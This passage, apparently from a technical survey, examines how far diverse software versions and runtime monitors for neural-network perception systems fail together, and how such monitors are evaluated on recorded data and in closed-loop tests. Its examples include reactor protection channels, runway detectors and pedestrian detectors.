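The best-known evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. It then ran on a million more, and the researchers compared its 241 results per test with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

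Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The overlap varied so much from pair to pair that measuring it for one pair reveals little about another. One program failed on 2,297 tests, and another, written at the other university, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. The first program shared only one failure with a program that failed on 427 tests, as expected under independence.

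About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson caution that the result holds for one small program and does not mean redundancy is useless.

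AI coding agents produced the same pattern forty years later. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems with 23 underlying models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both had failures, and in 87 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Many programs computed the circle through three points, but the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

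Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two correct programs always outvote it. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed on their own. The worst groups failed 419 times, because at least two members were wrong on the same tests.

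All these programs did the same job, whereas a monitor has a different and usually simpler one. Some software researchers have inferred that a checker should make different mistakes from the program it checks. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, point out that it had seemed just as reasonable to expect separate programmers to make different mistakes. They show that the formula for a program and its checker also contains a covariance whose sign is unknown. Engineers have good reason to hope for a small overlap when the tasks differ, but they still have to measure it.

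### Adding more checks

Suppose three checks in a row each catch 90% of the network's errors. If their misses are independent, 1 error in 1,000 gets through ($0.1^3$). If all three miss the same errors, 1 in 10 gets through, the same as with a single check.

Most real chains are probably in between. In the next table, each check still catches 90% of all errors, but some errors are ones that no check can catch, and the checks miss the others independently.

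| Share of errors that no check can see | Let through by three checks, per million errors | Let through by six checks, per million errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,700 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 50,100 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A shared blind spot of 1% makes three checks miss more than ten times as many errors as they would if their misses were independent. Adding three more checks barely reduces the misses but increases false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 2% of good outputs, independently of the others, six checks stop more than 11%. Ideally, the checks would miss different errors and raise false alarms on the same good outputs, but there is no reason to expect this.

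In *Mitigating potential deviations*, their guidance for the car industry, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov call the correlation between failures the key factor in how much diverse components help. Measuring how often real monitors fail together requires tests on recorded data.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. It arose from the Sizewell B reactor, which either of two protection systems can shut down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might reasonably claim it has no design faults, with some probability that they are mistaken.

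They call a channel *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. This differs from correctness, which engineers judge against requirements that are often quite detailed. A program can break a minor requirement and still be perfect, while one that correctly implements a mistaken specification may still fail critically. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and let $p_B$ now be the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

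1. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex channel does.
3. Whether the simple channel is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. For known values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, a failure of the complex channel on today's demand therefore reveals nothing about it.

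It follows that

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The covariance disappears because a hard situation can make an imperfect channel more likely to fail, but cannot make a perfect channel imperfect.

Littlewood and Rushby interpret $p_B$ as the share of channels, among all those that the same development process might produce, that would contain a critical fault. It is easy to misread as a failure rate. If $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000, but no machine need fail at that rate. In 99 projects out of 100 the system would never fail, and in the remaining one every copy sold might fail as often as the complex channel does alone.

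Both channels may also depend on the same misunderstanding of what safety requires. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a probability $C$ that both are certain to fail:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1 - C)\,P_A\,P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates for the two channels when no such common fault exists. They suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$, in line with a British nuclear guideline on how small a common-cause probability anyone may claim. With $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, repeats the calculation with $P_B = 10^{-3}$ and gets about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Making the simple channel ten times more trustworthy barely halves the bound, because $C$ now accounts for nearly all of it.

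A network that drives a car works continuously instead of waiting for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates for monitored systems:

$$\text{failure rate} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}.$$

Here $F_A$ is the rate at which the network violates a safety requirement, $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting violations, and $M_1$ is the rate of failures due to shared parts such as sensors. If the network violates a requirement once in 10,000 hours and $P_{B1}$ is 1 in 1,000, their product is $10^{-7}$ per hour. A shared camera fault once in a million hours would raise the bound elevenfold. The formula also holds only if an alarm leads to safety. In a Simplex system, engineers must either include the fallback in the claim of perfection or add its failure rate to the bound.

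### Needless activation

The rate of false alarms has a similar bound,

$$M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2},$$

where $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, $F_{B2}$ is its false-alarm rate if so, and $M_2$ covers shared parts. The network's own reliability does not appear, because only the monitor can raise an alarm. If a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby think $P_{B2}$ may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$. Testing can relax this. If failure-free tests support an $F_{B2}$ of about $10^{-3}$, a $P_{B2}$ of $10^{-3}$ gives the same product.

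American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997, illustrates the danger. The aircraft's roll rate really did exceed 40 degrees per second, but a monitor was designed to treat any rate above that as a sign of faulty data. It triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

Suppressing false alarms has risks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel although some tanks still held plenty. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel warning, but the warning computer discarded that signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have given an earlier warning and seems unlikely to cause many false ones.

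### When the assessor is unsure of both numbers

Nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If the network fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the monitor less too.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the requirements are sound. If they are, $p_A$ is 0.0005 and $p_B$ is 0.005; if not, both are eleven times as high. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is $1 \times 10^{-5}$. But the average of the products is $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by a factor of more than three.

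The term $C$ can account for this dependence if the assessor sets it high enough. Littlewood and Povyakalo found an alternative that needs no assumption about how the doubts are connected. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. But the result does not limit how high that probability could be in the other 15%.

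Evidence for perfection is also hard to collect. A monitor that passes every test may be perfect, or it may fail too rarely for the tests to show it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, recall their earlier finding that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even infinitely many successful tests do not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore replace it with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability of at most some tiny number $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ is the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, then

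$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B.$$

The proof has two cases. If the monitor is quasi-perfect, the system fails at most as often as the monitor, and if it is not, the system fails at most as often as the network.

How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on how often the monitor has to act. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years. An $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-4}$ gives a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands. For a million cars that each need their monitor once a year for ten years, the same 99% chance requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$. Testers would need some tens of thousands of failure-free trials to support the reactor's figure and billions to support the fleet's.

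### Whether a learned monitor can qualify

Littlewood and Rushby consider perfection most plausible for a channel that is very simple, mechanically verified, or preferably both. A single failure in the final assessment rules out a claim of perfection, and monitors learned from data usually miss something in their own tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts a learned sensor but keeps machine learning out of the guards that check its readings, because machine learning might make the guards' behaviour unverifiable. Fenn and colleagues add that if the switching logic is itself learned, assuring the whole arrangement may be at least as hard as assuring the network it guards.

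There is also a case for learned monitors. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes that a sufficiently restrictive monitor makes any network safe. A developer could therefore make a learned monitor miss less often by accepting more false alarms. The paper proposes a statistical guarantee instead of an absolute one. Quasi-perfection fits this well because $\varepsilon$ is a failure probability, although a car fleet would need an extremely small $\varepsilon$.

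Biondi and colleagues proposed a network small enough to verify completely. Such a network might even qualify as perfect, but proving this requires a specification. Control theory can provide one for a network that approximates the boundary of a safe set, but not for one that detects pedestrians in images.

Perfection also applies only to part of what a monitor does. Littlewood and Rushby separate the property that a monitor checks from the real event that the property is supposed to indicate. An engineer could prove that the runway monitor described earlier correctly compares the network's internal values with the permitted boxes. But values inside a box indicate a correct detection for some images and not for others, so that inference can be reliable but not perfect. Similarly, the arithmetic of a lidar distance rule may be perfect even though the lidar occasionally misses an obstacle.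 It seems safest to treat most learned perception monitors as ordinary imperfect channels, with a covariance that has to be measured.

### Coverage belongs to the pair

Engineers often measure a monitor's coverage once and then reuse it in the formula $\text{accident rate} = \text{hazard rate} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$. The formula is correct, but Popov and Strigini show that coverage is defined only for a specified primary controller, or a specified range of possible ones, because the controller determines which mistakes reach the monitor.

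Suppose a network creates 1,000 hazards in 10 million kilometres, and its monitor averts 950 of them. Coverage is 0.95. The developers retrain the network until it creates only 100 hazards over the same distance, and they reuse the old coverage to predict five accidents. What happens depends on which hazards remain:

| Network | Hazards averted | Hazards missed | True coverage | Accidents predicted from old coverage | Actual accidents |
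|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | 50 | 0.95 | 50 | 50 |
| Retraining removes only hazards that the monitor caught | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 5 | 50 |
| Retraining also adds hazards that the monitor misses | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 5 | 80 |
| Retraining removes all hazards that the monitor missed | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 |

In the third row, the car is more dangerous even though the network is ten times better. Popov and Strigini note that coverage can in principle move to any value between 0 and 1, and that an improvement is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without introducing new ones. Retraining a neural network does not guarantee this, and Terrosi and colleagues observed coverage falling in their driving simulation.

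A monitor's coverage can change even if the network does not. Suppose coverage is 0.99 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog, and the car drives in fog 10% of the time. Weighting by driving time gives an average of 0.94. But if half of all hazards arise in fog, the true coverage is about 0.75, and the monitor misses about four times as many hazards as we would expect from the 0.94 figure. Moving the car to a foggier city would lower coverage further.

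Artificial faults are a doubtful substitute for real ones. Popov and Strigini accept them for radiation damage to electronics, where a stronger beam produces the same mix of faults faster. For design faults, they see no reason why the faults a tester inserts should resemble those already in the product, and they warn that such tests could even rank competing products in the wrong order. Testing a monitor on artificially corrupted images raises the same doubt, because the network may make different kinds of mistakes in real use.

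The reliable remedy is to measure the monitor's coverage again with the retrained network, which takes longer as the network improves. If the monitor averts all of 300 hazards, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its coverage is at least 0.99. The original network creates 300 hazards in 3 million kilometres, but the retrained one takes 30 million.

A perfect monitor would avoid the problem, since its coverage is 1 with every network. This gives Littlewood and Rushby's bound a practical advantage. Retraining changes the network's failure rate, so testers have to measure that rate again, but retraining does not change the probability that the monitor is imperfect, as long as the safety requirements and conditions of use stay the same.

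## Tests of monitors on recorded data

Running a network and its monitor on recorded data is the easiest way to measure how often they fail together. Researchers keep a trained network fixed and give it images that people have labelled with the correct answers. For each image, they record whether the network was right and whether the monitor accepted the result. The test needs no vehicle, and other teams can repeat it exactly.

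### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Let $f(x_i)$ be the network's answer for image $i$ and $y_i$ the correct answer. Let $m(x_i)$ be 1 if the monitor rejects the answer and 0 if it accepts it. Three figures describe the result on $n$ images:

$$
\begin{aligned}
SG &= \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i)\neq y_i,\; m(x_i)=1\}\\
RH &= \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i)\neq y_i,\; m(x_i)=0\}\\
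AC &= \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i)= y_i,\; m(x_i)=1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

*Safety gain* (SG) is the share of images on which the monitor rejects a wrong answer. *Residual hazard* (RH) is the share on which it accepts a wrong answer, and *availability cost* (AC) is the share on which it rejects a correct one. Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 90 correct ones. The safety gain is then 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.09. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, here 0.10.

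Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced these measures in a broader form. There the safety gain is

$$SG = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{f,m}(x) - R_f(x)\big],$$

where $R$ adds up how safe the system is from the moment of the network's answer to the end of the trip, with the monitor ($R_{f,m}$) and without it ($R_f$). This version can be negative, because a rejection may lead to something worse than the error would have. Nobody can usually compute it, since that would take a model of everything that might happen next, so most tests count images instead. Counting treats all errors as equally dangerous. A pedestrian missed on the pavement weighs as much as one missed in front of the car.

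Most learned monitors output a score, and someone must choose the threshold for rejection. Researchers often postpone that choice by reporting the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1, but a working system still needs a threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that the few studies of how to set one typically assume that operating conditions will match those in training, although monitors are meant for cases in which they differ.

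### How learned monitors reach a verdict

The simplest monitors use the network's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, the *logits* $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the *softmax* function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

A softmax monitor rejects the network's answer if the largest softmax probability is below a threshold. An *energy* monitor rejects it if $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$ is low, where the $z_i$ are the logits. The two can give different results because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 6 and 5 give the top class a probability of 99.7%, and so do logits of 6, 0 and −1, but the energy monitor's value is about 12 in the first case and 6 in the second. The energy monitor can therefore reject an image whose logits are all unusually low even if its top softmax probability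 is high.

Other monitors measure how far an image lies from the training images, using the values in one of the network's internal layers. If $a$ is the list of these values for the new image, and the training images of a class have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance works like a count of standard deviations, corrected for values that tend to rise and fall together. A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about the shape of the data and measures the distance from a new image to the closest stored training images.

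Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for every training image that the network classified correctly. Their monitor rejects an answer if its on-off pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a permitted number of neurons. They tested it on a network that misreads 119 in 10,000 handwritten digits. The counts below are per 10,000 digits, converted from their percentages.

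| Neurons allowed to differ | Answers rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Allowing two differences makes each alarm about three times as likely to be justified, but the monitor then misses five out of six errors. Box monitors, such as the one in the runway system described earlier, store a range of values for each neuron instead of whether it is on or off.

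The monitors described earlier that compare several networks' answers use an *ensemble* of separately trained networks. *Monte Carlo dropout* imitates an ensemble by running a single network several times, each time with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Both methods require several runs per image. Networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of answers. The developers take $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on and compute for each one a score of 1 minus the softmax share of the correct class. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. For 999 images and an error rate of 5%, this is the 950th score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every class with a share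 of at least 0.3, and the monitor rejects the image unless the set contains exactly one class. The set contains the correct class at least 95% of the time on average over all images, but the single-class answers that the monitor accepts can be wrong more than 5% of the time. The proof also requires new images to come from the same source as the 999, so the guarantee does not hold in fog if those images were taken in clear weather.

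Engineers write the rules for consistency over time by hand for each application. One such rule is that a tracked pedestrian must not vanish in the middle of the road. More recently, researchers have also trained networks on labelled examples of another network's successes and failures.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Developers used to test many of these monitors on how well they detected unfamiliar images. They trained a network on one set of images, added images from other sources to the test images, and counted how many of the added images the monitor rejected. This count is a valid proxy for safety only if the network is right on familiar images and wrong on all others.

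*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption on three standard collections of small images, each paired with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained objects of new classes, three contained the original images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarially altered images. The 27 pairings were each tested with two network architectures, for a total of 54 tests.

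They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using labels that show where each image came from. In the tests with new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It missed the rest because they were on familiar images. With altered images, it missed a larger share and rejected many correct answers. One brightness setting, for example, lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each error.

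The 93% is probably too favorable, because it depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images and, unavoidably, every image of a new class. If half the images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses 6 of every 106 errors, or about 6%. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, which seems closer to ordinary driving, it misses 594 of every 694 errors, or 86%.

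Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, boxes, softmax, energy, and versions of the last two that cap the largest internal values before computing the score. The ranking depended on what they measured. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images, which is the usual test, so a developer relying on that test could have passed it over. They recommend scoring monitors on the network's errors, a task they named out-of-model-scope detection, and keeping unfamiliar images in the test set. Box monitors normally learn from all training images, including those the network gets wrong, which stretch the boxes. Leaving those images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were justified.

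The experiments covered only classification of small images, and they used the best threshold for each test, which a developer could not know in advance. But the main argument doesn't depend on those details, and others reached it independently. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that researchers promise to detect a classifier's failures but then test for an "outlier" label that is unrelated to the classifier.

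Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many of these monitors are flawed even as detectors of unfamiliar data. A network can be uncertain about a familiar image, and an unfamiliar image can produce ordinary internal values. Larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. This is a further reason to count such monitors as OMS checks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines an image as out of scope when the network's internal values lack the meaningful features on which its position estimate is known to rely. A monitor can check for these features in flight, but it cannot check whether the estimate is correct, and a network with the right features may still compute a wrong position.

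Scores also fail to carry over from one network to another. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on the same photographs and tested whether a softmax monitor could tell the photographs from random noise. The AUROC was 0.99 on one network and 0.33 on another. A value below 0.5 means that the network was usually more confident about the noise than about the photographs. The evidence is also narrow. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) lists 16 monitoring methods with their test data, and eight of them were tested on handwritten digits or the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Other tests are needed to establish how such monitors perform on a road or a runway.

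### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues' runway experiment is one of the few to evaluate ODD, OOD and OMS checks on the same network with the same measures. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70% (the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together). The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by this strict standard.

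The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted, which are the ones an aircraft would use.

| Checks in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
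| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three checks in series, the residual hazard falls from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the chain rejects 40.8% of all images to achieve this, and more than three quarters of the rejected results were correct. Rejecting the same share at random would have produced a safety gain of 8.2%, compared with the chain's 9.7%. A position system that uses the accepted images would still receive a wrong result 17.7% of the time.

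Most of the benefit came from the OMS check. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD check, 21% for the OOD check and 20% expected from random rejection. Adding the OOD check to the other two rejected another 13% of the images but barely changed the error rate among those accepted.

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the checks complement each other, and the figures support this in a limited sense. Each check was weak on its own, catching 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. If their misses were independent, the chain would catch 51%. It caught 48%, so there is no sign that the checks strongly tend to miss the same errors. Scoring the ODD check this way is somewhat unfair, because its purpose is to stop the network from working in conditions for which it has not been approved, yet rejecting a correct answer there still counts as lost availability. The researchers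 conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

They then corrupted the test images in five ways at three strengths and ran the OOD and OMS checks again. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD check could not have reacted. Six of the 15 cases show the range:

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
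|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OOD check rejected almost all noisy images, so it is a good alarm for a faulty camera but cannot separate usable images from unusable ones. In fog, it caught many errors but also rejected most of the correct results, which may be acceptable because the system's approved conditions exclude fog. But with medium-strength frosted blur, it missed about 85% of the errors, presumably because this blur barely changes the four image properties that the check measures.

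The OMS check did poorly throughout. It caught between 16% and 34% of the errors in the 12 cases without noise, similar to the 20% it caught on clean images. With noise, it caught between 6% and 12%. Under heavy noise, it rejected 46% of the correct results and only 6% of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that this monitor examines the internal values behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway altogether.

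### Missed people and vehicles

Missed objects are the errors that matter most on a road, and they are hard for a monitor to detect because the network outputs nothing suspicious. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for a lidar-based detector. It reduces the detector's internal values to simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum of each channel, and feeds those from four successive frames to a small network that estimates whether the detector has missed something. The test used 6,019 frames from 150 recorded driving scenes. In 918 frames, the detector had missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side.

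The AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame, so looking at several frames helped a little. What this means in practice depends on how many misses the monitor has to catch:

| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor must flag | Share of good frames it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

When set to catch 95% of the bad frames, the monitor would flag about 870 of the 918 bad frames and almost 3,900 of the 5,101 good ones. A car could not brake every time a frame was flagged, and Yatbaz and colleagues propose the monitor only as one computationally light signal among several. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. They suggest this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, one of which usually gets a high score.

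A monitor for camera images has done much better on familiar data. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) combined the internal values of an object detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They trained the monitor on about 58,000 photographs, labelled by whether the object detector had found every person. The object detector alone found 64.3% of the 10,777 people in a further 2,693 photographs. With the monitor's threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the object detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. With any of three OOD detectors in place of the monitor, this figure was only about 65%. The OOD detectors' AUROC for spotting photographs with a missed person was between 0.52 and 0.55, compared with 0.93 for the new monitor. These results strongly support the argument of Guérin and colleagues,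 although the comparison favours the new monitor because only it was trained on examples of failures.

The 84.5% figure has less practical value than it suggests, for two reasons. First, a photograph counts as unsafe if even one person is missed, which is more likely in a crowd. The monitor can therefore raise the figure partly by rejecting crowded scenes, where a car most needs its detector. Second, the benefit was smaller on unfamiliar images. Over six collections that included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, and a nearest-neighbour OOD detector reached 32.8%. On the bad-weather images, the most relevant for a car, the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results contradict this.

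Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to predict a camera detector's misses from the conditions alone, such as weather, time of day and image contrast. They trained several kinds of monitor on 6,127 driving images and used the 87% of 2,626 further images that fell inside the system's operating conditions for the test. Two standard methods, a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, did about as well as a monitor that decided at random. The researchers' own monitor, which learns readable rules, rarely rejected a correct result, but its safety gain was under 2%. For the misses they classed as hazardous, where the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead, its safety gain was zero. A neural-network monitor caught most of those misses and wrongly rejected 77% of all images. (These figures are rough. Safety gain and residual hazard should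 add up to the same total for every monitor in the comparison, and they don't.)

The best detection rate comes from a monitor that checks a hand-written rule about behaviour over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the rule that a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang wrote the rule in temporal logic and generated the monitor's code from it automatically. They ran a camera-based detector through 100 ordinary simulated driving scenes and 100 difficult ones with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult runs, the detector broke the rule without any internal sign of trouble, which they call a *silent failure*. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

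The monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures, a rate of 93.5%, but with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the actual rate of false alarms in ordinary scenes could be as high as 3.6%. They give no rate for the 69 difficult runs without a failure, where false alarms seem most likely. The test is also partly circular, because the researchers defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor checks. It therefore measures how well the monitor can apply the rule without knowing where the pedestrians really are, and provides little evidence on whether the rule covers the dangerous cases. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule would probably also miss a pedestrian whom the detector never picks up, since there would be no earlier detection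 to compare with.

### What recorded data leave out

In a recording, a rejection by the monitor does not change the next image, so the test cannot show whether the car would have braked in time or whether another car would have hit it from behind. The counting version of safety gain can't be negative, because it treats every rejection as harmless. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating monitors inside the complete system, by running the same scenario with and without the monitor.

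The order of the errors also matters, and an average over images doesn't show it. The runway chain's rejection rate of 40.8% could mean that an aircraft loses four images in ten throughout every approach, which it could probably bridge with its other sensors, or that it loses every image in four approaches out of ten. In the system that Salvi and colleagues analysed, tracking software keeps a car's track for nine missed frames, and a crash follows only after another five. A car that is hard to recognise in one frame is usually hard to recognise in the next, so misses tend to come in runs. If the detector instead missed the car in 20% of frames, independently each time, 14 misses in a row would almost never happen.

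Similar frames also make a test smaller than it looks. If $n$ frames come from scenes of $m$ frames each, and results within a scene have a correlation of $\rho$, the frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The lidar test had about 40 frames per scene. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an assumption, its 6,019 frames would be worth about 300. The published error margins don't reflect this, because they describe how much the results varied when the researchers retrained the monitor, with the same scenes each time. Dario and colleagues avoided a related mistake by keeping all images of a runway in the same part of the data, so that the network could not train on one image of a runway and meet a nearly identical one in the test.

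Recordings of this size contain few of the events that cause accidents. In the test by Salvi and colleagues, hazardous misses made up about half a percent of the images, roughly a dozen, and one or two more or fewer would change the ranking of the monitors. Even if a monitor let no error through in 2,212 independent images, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 740, at 95% confidence. At ten images per second, that is one undetected error about every 74 seconds.

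## Experiments with the whole control loop running

In a closed-loop test, the monitor's alarm changes what the machine does next, so testers can see whether it came early enough and whether the fallback helped. For example, consider a car travelling at 50 km/h whose brakes take effect after half a second and then slow it at 7 m/s². If the monitor raises the alarm 25 metres from an obstacle, the car stops with about 4 metres to spare. At 15 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. Both alarms would count as correct detections in a test on recorded data.

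Tests of the whole control loop need an environment that reacts to the car, so most run in a simulator, and their results depend on how realistically it models traffic, sensors and brakes.

### Further training behind a fixed monitor

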